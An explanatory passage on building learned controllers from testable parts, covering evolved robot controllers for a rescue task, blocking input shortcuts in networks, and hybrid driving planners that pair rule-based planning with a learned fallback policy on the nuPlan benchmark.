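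Engineers can have separately testable parts without writing them by hand. In *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, the same researchers evolved separate networks for the stages of a rescue task and then evolved others to switch between them. Ten attempts to evolve a network for leaving a room produced networks that succeeded 52% of the time on average, but the best succeeded 96% of the time. Because the researchers had scored this stage separately, they could keep the best network. The complete controller succeeded in more than 90% of trials, both in simulation and on a real robot.

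Blocking a shortcut is harder when the network can get the same information from another input. Removing a robot's joint readings, for instance, may not be enough if its cameras also show the arm, so a designer has to test whether the network can still use the shortcut.

Some recent driving systems restrict when a learned policy acts rather than what information it receives. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that adding a rule-based component substantially raises learned planners' scores on the nuPlan benchmark, and calls such combinations the most effective planners on it. That ranking comes from the original nuPlan benchmark, whose reactive traffic may favour rule-based planning.

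In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the rule-based planner PDM drives by default. A learned policy takes over only when every plan PDM proposes would crash, leave the road or make no progress. This keeps ordinary driving easy to interpret and lets the car attempt manoeuvres that the rules cannot produce. But the learned policy tends to overfit to the traffic it trained with, and it takes control in the unusual situations where that weakness is most likely to matter.
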